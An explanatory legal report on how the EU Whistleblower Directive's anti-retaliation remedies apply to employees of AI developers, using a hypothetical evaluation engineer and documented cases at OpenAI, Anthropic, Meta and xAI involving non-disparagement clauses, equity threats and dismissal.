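# Anti-retaliation remedies in the EU Whistleblower Directive and how they fit employment at AI developers

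## What the Directive protects and how a retaliation case runs

*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, better known as the EU Whistleblower Directive, requires the EU's 27 member states to protect people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work and report it. It covers fields such as product safety, financial services, data protection and the environment. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Directive bans retaliation but offers no rewards for reporting. People who suffer retaliation have several remedies: immunity from liability for breaking confidentiality, a ban on contracts that waive these rights, a presumption in court that the harm was retaliation, temporary orders while the case is pending, and compensation.

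The EU adopted the Directive after insiders helped expose several scandals, including LuxLeaks (secret tax deals in Luxembourg) and Dieselgate (car makers cheating on emissions tests). The European Economic and Social Committee's *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* cites a 2017 survey in which 5 per cent of Europeans had experienced or witnessed corruption and 81 per cent of those had not reported it, mainly because they feared retaliation. Koivula (Future of Life Institute) and Koch (AI Whistleblower Initiative) argue that insiders who speak up matter even more at AI companies, because the technology moves fast and regulators often have little information.

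### Why the case runs under national law

A directive is a type of EU law that sets a result and leaves each member state to write the national law that achieves it, called the transposition. Article 29 of the Directive names the member states as its addressees, and the Court of Justice of the EU has long held that a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private party. So an employee suing a private company for retaliation normally sues under a national statute, such as the Irish, French or German one, rather than under Article 21 of the Directive.

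National judges must still interpret the national statute in line with the Directive as far as its wording allows. States may give more protection than the Directive requires, but they may not use it to justify cutting protection that already existed. If a statute plainly falls short and cannot be interpreted to comply, the employee loses that point against her employer. She can then only bring a claim against the state for transposing the Directive incorrectly, which is slow and hard to win.

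All 27 member states have now transposed the Directive, though most missed the deadline of 17 December 2021. On 6 March 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany, Luxembourg, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Estonia a total of €39 million for missing it, according to Law360's *CJEU fines five EU Member States €39m for delayed transposition* (2025). The Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026), a status page that civil-society groups use to follow the Directive, lists none of the 27 as fully compliant yet. In its July 2024 review, the European Commission found widespread faults in the national laws, but by April 2026 it had brought no enforcement action over them.

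The most detailed comparison of the national laws is *Raising the Floor*, published in April 2026 by the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that defends whistleblowers, and the Whistleblowing International Network. It scores the laws of all 27 member states, as they stood on 31 December 2025, against 20 standards drawn from the Directive, the case law of the European Court of Human Rights, a Council of Europe recommendation and the UN convention against corruption. A state earns one point for each standard its law meets in substance, half a point where the protection has material gaps, and nothing where the protection is missing or cannot work. The average score was 14.2 out of 20. Cyprus and Romania scored highest, with 18 each, and Germany scored lowest, with 10.

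That average is a poor guide to any one lawsuit. All 20 standards weigh the same, so a state loses as much for thin public education about whistleblowing as for a burden of proof that never shifts. The researchers also read mainly statutes, because a full comparison of judgments across 27 legal systems was not feasible, so the scores barely reflect how courts treat whistleblowers. A second expert checked each assessment, and the study names further country specialists for 15 states, including Ireland and France. It names none for Germany, so Germany's last place is worth checking against the German statute.

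*Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) notes that the Directive itself scored 16.5 out of 20 on an earlier list of best practices, so an average of 14.2 does not mean that the typical state breaks the Directive on six counts. The scores on individual areas are more useful to a claimant than the average. States did well on whom the law protects and which acts it bans, but badly on the areas that decide a case, which are proof, money while the case is pending, and compensation. The study attributes Germany's low score to these last three areas and finds no lack of reporting channels there.

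Article 27(3) required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive has worked, and the Commission later planned to finish in the last quarter of 2026. The work was still going on when experts from the member states met in Brussels on 27 November 2026 with preliminary findings of the supporting study on the agenda, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije). Nowers expects that the finished evaluation could lead to a revision, and reports a worry among civil-society groups that a Commission intent on cutting red tape might weaken the text.

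Guidance from the Court of Justice on the remedies would help national judges, but at least one case that could have provided it ended without an answer. In *Čurilla*, an administrative court in Bratislava asked about Articles 20 and 21, which concern support for reporting persons and protection against retaliation. The Court found no need to answer because changed circumstances had left the questions without purpose, even though similar disputes were pending before the same Slovak court (Court of Justice of the EU, *Order of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 18 November 2025*, 2025). A Belgian reference from November 2024 concerns a different matter, the exemption in Article 3(3)(b) for legal and medical professional privilege.

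### Who qualifies

Article 4 of the Directive applies to people who report information they acquired through work. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, former workers, and job applicants who learned the information during recruitment. Colleagues who help with a report, or who might suffer retaliation for their connection to it, can use the protective measures too.

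The reporting person must also have had reasonable grounds to believe, when she reported, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope. Article 6 contains no test of motive, so an engineer who resents her manager qualifies on the same terms as any other. She can still be protected if an investigation later disproves her report.

A whistleblower may report inside the company first or, under Article 10, go straight to a competent authority. Under Article 6(4), a report to an EU body qualifies for protection on the same conditions as a report to a national authority. This matters for AI because the Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models. Koivula and Koch nevertheless expect the strongest protection to come from reporting to national authorities, which can pass the case on.

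Article 15 sets stricter conditions for protecting public disclosure. It protects a person who has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, if no appropriate action followed in time. The normal limit is three months, but an authority can take six in justified cases. Article 15 also protects a person who goes public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or probably not lead to effective action.

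### What changed for AI on 2 August 2026

Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them. Before it took effect on 2 August 2026, staff at an AI developer had to fit their concern under an area the Directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or data protection, and they can still do so.

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, while the Directive works through national statutes. Six later laws had amended the Directive by the end of 2024, but the AI Act was not one of them, so the Directive's annex of covered laws does not name it. A national statute that copies the annex may leave out the AI Act until parliament adds it, a lag that Koivula and Koch foresaw in some states. An employee affected by this gap would argue that Article 87 applies directly and that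 the judge should interpret the statute accordingly. Her employer would answer that a court cannot add to a closed list by interpretation. Her argument seems the better one if the statute has any general wording that could cover the AI Act, and much weaker if it has none.

There are also fewer breaches to report than there would have been under the original timetable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law in force since 27 July 2026, leaves Article 87 unchanged but postpones the core duties for high-risk AI systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as certain biometric systems, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the existing safety legislation listed in Annex I. A company that skips a high-risk check in 2026 therefore does not yet break those provisions.

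An employee who reports it anyway could argue that the Directive already covers a company plainly heading for a breach in December 2027, because it covers potential breaches that are "very likely to occur". The test for scope is reasonable belief, so she could also argue that she made an honest mistake about the date. Both arguments are open to attack, because a breach more than a year away may never happen and the starting dates are public.

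Other duties already apply. The AI Act's bans on certain practices have been in force since February 2025, and new bans on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026. The amending law also leaves in place the duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, and keep them secure. Koivula and Koch use inadequate cybersecurity, a breach of Article 55, as their example of what an employee could safely report. They leave open whether the protection extends to risks from a model that the company uses only internally.

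### An engineer's case

A hypothetical case shows how the rules work together. An evaluation engineer tests models at the EU subsidiary of a US AI developer. She earns €150,000 a year and holds a grant of 3,200 share units, which are promises of company shares or their value. Each quarter for four years, 200 units vest, meaning they become hers. If each unit is worth €200, the grant is worth €640,000, and the units that vest each year are worth €160,000, slightly more than her salary.

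In her 21st month, which falls after 2 August 2026, she learns that the company put a model on the EU market without the risk assessment that Article 55 requires. She reports this to the authorities. In month 22 her manager gives her a poor rating. In month 23 the company takes her off her project, and in month 24 it dismisses her, just after her eighth quarterly instalment vests. She now has 1,600 vested units, worth €320,000, and loses the chance to vest another 1,600 worth the same.

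As she leaves, the company then offers her an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company even with facts that are already public. If she refuses to sign, or signs and later breaks the promise, she could lose her vested units as well.

The example places her workplace in Dublin, Paris and Munich in turn, with all other facts unchanged, so that Irish, French and German law each apply. She qualifies for protection under the Directive's conditions. She learned of the breach at work and reported it to an authority, which she may do without reporting internally first. She needs reasonable grounds for her belief, such as a release file missing the assessment it should contain. She would keep her protection even if the assessment later turned up in another team's folder.

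### What counts as retaliation

Article 5(11) defines retaliation as any direct or indirect act or omission in a work-related context that is prompted by a report or public disclosure and that causes, or may cause, unjustified detriment to the reporting person. "Omission" covers a withheld promotion. "May cause" means that a poor rating in month 22 can be retaliation before it costs the engineer a bonus. "Prompted" requires a causal link, which is the hardest part for an employee to prove because her managers know the reasons and hold the messages that might reveal them. "Unjustified" leaves the employer a defence. For example, a company that was closing her whole team anyway may show that she would have lost her job without any report.

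Article 19 bans threats and attempts as well, and then lists 15 forms that retaliation can take. They fall into four groups.

| Group | Forms that Article 19 lists | In the engineer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the work | Suspension, lay-off or dismissal; refusal to renew a temporary contract or make it permanent, or ending it early; cancelling a contract for goods or services; cancelling a licence or permit | Dismissal in month 24 |
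| Holding back a career | Demotion or withheld promotion; new duties, place or hours of work, or lower pay; withheld training; a negative assessment or reference | Poor rating in month 22; removal from her project in month 23 |
| Punishment and pressure | Disciplinary measures and penalties, including financial ones; coercion, harassment or ostracism; discrimination or unfair treatment; psychiatric or medical referrals | Pressure to sign the exit agreement |
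| Harm beyond the job | Damage to reputation, particularly on social media; loss of business or income; blacklisting, by formal or informal agreement across a sector | Loss of share units; other developers refusing to hire her |

The list is not exhaustive, because it is introduced by the words "in particular". It does not include share units by name, but a lawyer for the engineer would plead the two nearest entries, financial loss and financial penalties.

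### The remedies, from report to judgment

An employee who reports has probably promised her employer secrecy, and reporting breaks that promise. Article 21(2) of the Directive removes the liability if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This condition is in addition to those in Article 6. Handing over a three-page release record would easily meet it, but handing over the model's full source code probably would not. Article 21(3) also protects her from liability for how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in its own right. Before reporting, she can seek the free, independent advice that Article 20 requires states to make available, and in some states an authority can certify that she qualifies for protection.

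The detriments start in month 22, and the Article 19 ban on retaliation applies separately to the rating, the move and the dismissal. Article 24, the waiver ban, is the key provision for the exit agreement. Under it, no agreement, policy or condition of employment may remove or limit the Directive's rights and remedies, including an agreement made before any dispute to use private arbitration. The waiver ban covers only those rights and remedies, so it would not void a promise to stay silent about unrelated matters.

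If she sues, Article 21(5) requires her to establish only that she reported and that she suffered a detriment. The court then presumes retaliation, and the company has to prove that it acted on duly justified grounds. She suffered three detriments within three months of a report, which under ordinary rules would have been her main evidence of motive. Under the reversed burden of proof, she should not need to show motive at all. If the company sues her instead, for breach of secrecy or for defamation, Article 21(7) lets her rely on the report to have the claim dismissed. Article 20 gives her legal aid in criminal and cross-border civil cases under existing EU rules, and in other cases as far as national law provides it.

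A lawsuit takes time, though, and her salary of €12,500 a month has stopped. Nowers summarises interviews that the VoiceGuard project held with 16 whistleblowers and 32 lawyers, judges, psychologists and other supporters in six member states. They described retaliation as immediate and justice as slow to follow. Article 21(6) of the Directive addresses this delay by providing access to remedial measures "as appropriate", including interim relief until the proceedings end, "in accordance with national law". An interim order could keep her salary running or put her back in her post. Member states decide which orders exist, how fast a judge must rule and what she has to show.

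At judgment, Article 21(8) requires remedies and full compensation for the damage, in accordance with national law. Article 23 requires effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for anyone who retaliates, hinders a report, brings vexatious proceedings or reveals the reporting person's identity. It also requires penalties for people who knowingly report false information.

The Directive is thus firm on immunity and proof and looser on interim orders and money. The looser provisions, where states had the most freedom, are among those on which the Government Accountability Project found national laws weak. That freedom may explain those weaknesses, but it doesn't explain why many states also fell short on proof, where Article 21(5) leaves them little choice. Neither Article 21(8) nor Article 23 sets an amount, so what the engineer recovers for her lost salary and for share units worth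 €640,000, half of them still unvested, depends on the law where she works.

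## What AI developers have put in contracts and done to staff who spoke out

The exit agreement in the engineer's case closely resembles one that OpenAI used until May 2024. OpenAI's is the best-documented case of an AI developer using pay to keep former staff quiet, because a journalist obtained the paperwork and the company then admitted much of its contents. For other developers, the evidence ranges from a company's own admission to untested claims in a lawsuit. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain, where the Directive does not apply.

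### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a reporter at the American news site Vox, reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a nondisclosure agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives (quoted in Willison, 2024). Even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars.

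Technology workers usually treat vested equity as money already earned. At OpenAI it often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that a threat to take it back was "egregious and unusual".

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the next day. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling it, which he said he had not known about. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

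On 22 May Vox published documents that made this account hard to accept. One was a separation letter, signed by Kwon and the head of personnel, that required departing employees to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units. The other, which Altman signed on 10 April 2023, set up the holding company that manages OpenAI's equity. It contained the same 60-day rule, and it also let OpenAI reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed and decide which holders could take part in share sales. The signatures prove that senior executives approved these terms as company policy, though not that Altman or Kwon had read the clauses.

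In practice, some departing employees had much less than 60 days. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

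Most of the former employees gave in, according to Vox. One refused the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped telling him that it could cancel his units and told him instead that people who did not sign could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders of a private company's shares can turn them into cash. Because OpenAI was private, a person shut out of these sales might own units worth millions and have no way to sell them. Altman's statement that the company had never taken back vested equity would still have been true. Asked about the tactic, a spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

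OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. It promised former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised not to enforce non-disparagement or non-solicitation clauses, and to drop non-disparagement from its standard exit paperwork. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of former staff. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not yet promised never to exclude anyone from a share sale for refusing to sign or for criticising the company.

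It is less clear whether anyone lost equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the spring of 2024, wrote that he had turned down the agreement so that he could criticise OpenAI openly, and Quartz reported that he lost his equity as a result. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested units. Both accounts could be true if he assumed his units were lost when he refused to sign, but the company never formally cancelled them. Either way, the threat worked on most people without OpenAI having to carry it out.

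Vox had written mainly about people who wanted to criticise OpenAI in public. A complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, concerned reports to the authorities, which the Directive protects most readily. The complaint was a letter to the SEC's chair, sent on 1 July 2024 on behalf of one or more anonymous whistleblowers. ABC News reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* that they wanted the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from going to regulators.

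Senator Charles Grassley obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023. He also asked how often employees had requested to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. That question makes sense only if he believed staff needed the company's permission. The complaint called the agreements illegal, but neither it nor Grassley's letter establishes that they were.

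### The call for a right to warn

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI's reversal, 13 current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name.

In the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to share it, and that broad confidentiality agreements stop employees from telling the public. Whistleblower laws help little, in their view, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the group were not yet regulated. The AI Act has since turned some of those risks into reportable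 breaches in the EU. An employee who fears a risk that no EU law addresses still has the problem the letter describes.

The signatories asked developers to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
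3. It will support open criticism, including in public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories limited the fourth principle by accepting that staff should try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists, before going public. This is close to the order Article 15 of the Directive normally requires. Many companies would find the fourth principle the hardest to accept, since they would have to tolerate the release of confidential material. OpenAI's reversal had already met most of the first principle, apart from the mutual agreements and the open question about share sales.

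### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also used non-disparagement clauses. McCandlish, one of its cofounders, wrote in an online discussion that the company had included them by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing equity by criticising the company. He added that Anthropic had come to see routine use of the clauses as conflicting with its mission and had been removing them from its standard agreements since 1 June 2024.

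Some of the clauses were secret. McCandlish did not deny that Anthropic had offered confidential non-disparagement agreements, and he told people who had signed one that they were now free to disclose it. He regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this point. Another participant in the discussion disputed that they were unclear, saying the agreements they had seen plainly forbade any mention of the clause. Permission to disclose an agreement also does not by itself release anyone from it, and Anthropic said it would keep honouring its existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

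Anthropic's admission matters for the engineer because it covers ordinary employment contracts outside the United States. A clause in an employment contract binds her from the first day, before she has seen anything worth reporting, whereas she can still bargain over an exit agreement or refuse to sign it. McCandlish did not name the countries, so it is unclear whether any of the contracts were in the EU.

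Press reports in April 2025 described non-compete terms in Britain that kept some Google DeepMind staff from joining a rival for up to a year on full pay. Even with pay, a year away is a setback in a field that changes as fast as AI. Terms like these are not retaliation in themselves, because they also apply to people who never criticised anyone. They could become part of it if a company routinely released leavers early and held only a whistleblower to the full year.

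DeepMind has also tightened its rules on publishing research, according to Fortune (2026). Researchers at Zeki, a firm that tracks where AI talent moves, think this may have made the lab less attractive to staff who want to publish. Such rules restrict what employees can say about their own work, but they protect commercial secrets and don't necessarily have anything to do with safety complaints.

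### Meta's order against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Meta, which owns Facebook and develops AI models, went further than OpenAI and enforced a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy from 2011 until the company fired her in 2017. She then signed a severance agreement that barred her from disparaging the company and sent disputes to private arbitration, where an arbitrator paid by the parties decides instead of a court. Her 2025 memoir, *Careless People*, alleges misconduct by senior executives and describes chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's efforts to win favour with Chinese officials. The book is not about AI safety, but the same clauses would work the same way against an AI engineer.

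Meta began arbitration on 7 March 2025 and had an interim order by 12 March, according to Wynn-Williams's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). She did not attend the hearing, but her publisher, Macmillan, did and argued that the arbitration agreement did not bind it. The emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, found that Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without an order, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025). He ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book and, as far as she could, to stop its publication, but did not order the publisher to do anything. The order also bars her from disparaging Meta or its employees, even if she believes her comments are true, according to The Washington Times (2025).

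A Meta spokesman, Andy Stone, said the ruling confirmed that the book was "false and defamatory". But the arbitrator reportedly found only that Meta would probably succeed in showing that she had broken a contract, and a true statement can break a contract that forbids criticism.

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in a federal court in California on 25 June 2026. Ortutay (2026) summarises her account in *‘Careless People’ author claims Meta surveilled her for a year*. She says Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause. She alleges that company representatives went to her public appearances for more than a year and photographed her to document her silence. She says Meta objected even to her sitting silently on a panel at a British literary festival, because the other panellists were critics of the company. Her British lawyer, Ravi Naik, says in Pan Macmillan's *Careless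 People author Sarah Wynn Williams sues Meta* that the threatened payments extend to every sale of the book.

Meta replies that she accepted a large severance payment, broke the agreement that came with it and is now using the courts to sell books that are "divorced from reality". It puts the payment at $780,000 (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). At $50,000 a breach, she would owe more than that after sixteen breaches.

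Her lawyers argued that the arbitrator had exceeded his authority and violated the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution. They also invoked an American law against forced arbitration of sexual harassment disputes, because she says she suffered harassment at Facebook. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 4 September 2026 the judge ruled against her on the narrower ground that she had given up her right to challenge the interim order in court by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for over a year before suing. The arbitrator had made that order within five days, and it still bound her almost 18 months later. In the EU, the waiver ban could apply to both the non-disparagement clause and the arbitration clause.

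### A dismissal at xAI and the promises in company policies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta used contracts to restrain people who had left, while a lawsuit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleges retaliation against a current employee. The engineer sued in a California state court on 9 June 2026, claiming that xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot Grok, according to Berg (2026), in *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he now runs a think tank on AI safety.

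A complaint gives only one side, and nothing in it has been proven. Still, this episode is the closest to the engineer's case because the alleged sequence is the same, with an employee raising a concern about a model and the company then dismissing him. xAI could accept every date and still deny that it dismissed him because of his warnings. Under the Directive's reversed burden of proof, it would have to prove its reason for the dismissal.

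Some companies promise in writing not to retaliate. OpenAI's internal policy on raising concerns, published in October 2024, prohibits retaliation against employees who raise them. An employee could quote such a promise in court, and a manager who ignores it makes the company look worse. But the company writes the policy, can change it and usually investigates complaints under it. The contracts and equity plan are also worth reading alongside any policy, because OpenAI's exit paperwork threatened vested equity for years while its chief executive, by his own account, did not know.

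### What happened to 30 earlier whistleblowers

The cases at AI developers are too few to show how often retaliation follows a report. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, looked at other industries. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases are mostly American, run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each case, they spent up to three hours looking for 58 items of information in interviews, news reports and academic sources. They left an item blank if the evidence was unclear, so many results are ranges. The lower figure assumes that none of the unclear cases had the feature, and the higher figure assumes that all of them did.

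Between 17 and 20 of the whistleblowers (57 to 67 per cent) suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common form, at 27 to 37 per cent, and 20 to 30 per cent lost their jobs unjustly. Four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43 to 57 per cent, helped the careers of 17 to 30 per cent, and had little or no effect on the rest.

At least 13 people had their careers damaged, and at most nine lost their jobs unjustly. At least four were therefore harmed in some other way. Beri and Baker do not break this group down, so it is unclear whether bad reviews, lost promotions or rejection by other employers caused the harm.

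These percentages are a poor estimate of the risk an AI engineer faces. With only 30 cases, chance alone could move the retaliation figure by about 18 percentage points in either direction. The lists contain famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out, and a dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous, which probably pushes the figure up. But journalists may never learn of a withheld promotion, which pushes it down. The sample also ends before today's AI developers became large employers. The study supports only the conclusion that retaliation is common enough among known whistleblowers for an engineer to plan for it.

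### How well each practice is documented

The practices at AI developers fall into four kinds, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Practice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy terms | OpenAI's exit documents; Anthropic's admission; the arbitrator's order for Meta | Strong. The companies dispute the effect or fairness of some terms, but not that they used them |
| Equity terms | OpenAI's separation letter, holding-company papers and emails to leavers | Strong for the threat; disputed as to whether anyone lost units |
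| Quiet career damage | Beri and Baker's figures on careers in other industries | Weak and indirect |
| Blacklisting | No documented instance in any of the episodes above | None from these cases |

The ranking partly reflects how much written evidence each practice leaves. Secrecy and equity terms have to be in writing to bind anyone, so a single leaked contract can expose them. A manager can lower a rating or reassign a project for many legitimate reasons, and never has to write down the real one. The engineer's poor rating and her removal from her project are actions of this kind. Even the xAI lawsuit, which is about an open dismissal, depends on a motive that the company can contest.

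Blacklisting is even harder to trace, because the people who take part work for companies that have no contract with the victim. None of the episodes includes one developer asking another not to hire someone. Developers readily hire from each other, according to figures that Zeki gave Fortune. Of the people who left Google DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. However, these figures cover everyone who left, with no separate breakdown for people who had raised concerns.

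The same figures also show how few employers a blacklist would need to include. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, though their source for this is one insider's essay about gossip in San Francisco. If Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all turned the engineer down after a few private calls, she would be shut out of the companies that hired 60 per cent of the people who left DeepMind, and they would probably not tell her why in their rejection letters.

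## Immunity from liability for breaking confidentiality

Like Sarah Wynn-Williams, the engineer faces a demand for money for breaking an agreement. Soon after her dismissal, the company's lawyers write that she violated her nondisclosure agreement by giving the authorities a three-page release record, and they threaten to sue her for damages.

Whether that claim could succeed depends on four paragraphs of Article 21. Article 21(2) covers handing over the record, and Article 21(3) covers how she obtained it. Article 21(4) leaves everything else to ordinary law. Article 21(7) gives her a defence if the company sues.

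### Who is immune, and from which claims

Under Article 21(2) of the EU Whistleblower Directive, a person who reports information in line with the Directive does not breach any restriction on disclosing it and incurs no "liability of any kind" for the report. The restriction may be a contract term, a company policy or a legal duty of secrecy. The liability may be civil, criminal, administrative or employment-related, according to Recital 91, one of the numbered introductory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles of an EU law. Immunity from employment-related liability matters to someone who still has her job, because the company cannot discipline her for disclosing confidential information in her report.

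The same immunity applies to a public disclosure only if the disclosure meets the conditions of Article 15. If the engineer had posted the release record online on the day she found it, with no emergency or other ground under that article, she would have had no immunity.

Article 21(7) protects a wider group, including a colleague who helped the whistleblower find the record. It also lists the lawsuits these people are most likely to face. A company might sue them for defamation, copyright infringement, breach of secrecy or data protection rules, disclosure of trade secrets, or compensation under private, public or collective labour law. Disclosing a single internal test report could lead to most of these claims. The company owns the text, the results may be trade secrets, the names in it are personal data, and a manager who looks careless in it may claim defamation.

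Directive (EU) 2016/943 lets a company sue people who unlawfully acquire, use or disclose its trade secrets. Under Article 21(7) of the Whistleblower Directive, a report that meets that directive's conditions is a lawful disclosure under the trade-secrets law. If a report does not meet those conditions, the company keeps its usual trade-secret remedies.

Article 3 limits the immunity by leaving in place the rules on classified information, the confidentiality of lawyers and doctors, judges' deliberations and criminal procedure. An engineer who hands over classified material from a defence project, or her company's private messages to its lawyers, cannot rely on Article 21 for those disclosures.

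The European Commission's *Implementation and application of Directive 2019/1937* (2024) found that most member states had further narrowed the protection in Article 21(7) in their national laws, for example by leaving out helpers, certain types of lawsuit or public disclosures. Several had also added conditions to Article 21(2), such as requiring the reporting person to have acted in good faith.

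### The necessity test

To be immune, the engineer must have had reasonable grounds to believe that reporting the information was necessary for revealing a breach. This test depends on what she could reasonably believe when she reported, so she is protected even if it turns out that the authority already had a copy of the record.

The test applies to each piece of information, not just to the decision to report. Under recital 91, the protection does not extend to "superfluous information" that the person revealed without reasonable grounds. If the engineer sent the whole folder, including a plan for next year's models, the company could sue over the plan, but its claim over the release record would still fail. Article 21(4) has the same effect for facts unrelated to the breach, such as a manager's salary or health.

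Background material is harder to judge. An 80-page evaluation report might show that the model gave dangerous advice in tests, which would explain why the missing risk assessment mattered. The company could answer that the release record alone was enough to reveal the breach. It could also argue that documents are never strictly necessary, since recital 43 protects people who raise reasonable suspicions without positive evidence. That argument goes too far, because recital 92 expressly protects people who copy documents. A more sensible test for a court would be whether the authority needed the material to understand and check the allegation. That test would probably protect disclosure of the pages on dangerous advice but not those on the model's coding speed.

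How much she could owe for a mistake also depends on who receives the information. Article 16(4) forbids authorities to use or disclose trade secrets beyond what they need to follow up the report. If the engineer sends an authority the product plan by mistake, the company will struggle to prove much loss. Loss would be easier to prove if she published the plan, because the company's rivals could read it.

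### Using the defence in court

If the company sues the engineer for breaching the nondisclosure agreement, she can rely on her report to ask the court to dismiss the case. She first has to show that she made the report, and under recital 90, the authority should give her documents that confirm it. Under recital 97, the company must then prove that she does not meet the Directive's conditions. It might try to show that she knew the release record was a discarded draft.

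Article 21(7) itself does not mention this burden of proof, and a recital cannot add a rule that the article lacks. A court in a state whose statute does not address the point might therefore expect the engineer to prove her own reasonable grounds. The reversed burden of proof in Article 21(5) is a separate rule that applies when she sues over a detriment.

The Directive also gives her a right to seek dismissal of the case but sets no deadline for the court to decide. If the judge leaves the question until trial, she could spend a year or more paying lawyers to defeat a hopeless claim. In France, *LOI n° 2022-401 du 21 mars 2022* (Journal officiel, 2022), which transposed the Directive, lets a defendant ask the judge to make the claimant pay an advance on her legal costs. She must present facts suggesting that she made a protected report and that the lawsuit aims to obstruct it. If the report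 has badly damaged her finances, she can also ask for living costs. The Directive's penalties for vexatious lawsuits are a further deterrent.

### Getting hold of the evidence

A company that cannot sue over the report may complain instead about how the employee got the documents. Article 21(3) protects her from liability for acquiring or accessing the information she reports, unless doing so was a "self-standing criminal offence". Four hypothetical acts at an AI developer show how this works.

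**Copying an evaluation report she is allowed to read.** Recital 92 covers an employee who copies a document she can lawfully access, or takes it off the premises, even if her contract makes it company property. The engineer is therefore protected when she copies the report, but how much of it she can hand over depends on the necessity test.

**Forwarding internal chat logs.** Her access to messages in a channel she belongs to is no harder to justify than her access to the report. Recital 92 even lists reading a co-worker's emails as an example of protected access, if it raises only civil, administrative or employment liability. The content is a bigger problem because chat logs mix business with private life. She could justify sending the exchange in which managers agreed to skip the risk assessment, but not two years of the channel, including colleagues' jokes and sick leave.

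The recital also protects access to files that an employee does not normally use for her work. An engineer who opens a folder that the company forgot to lock should therefore be immune from a civil claim. If she uses a colleague's password or defeats an access control, she may commit a computer crime, which is governed by national criminal law.

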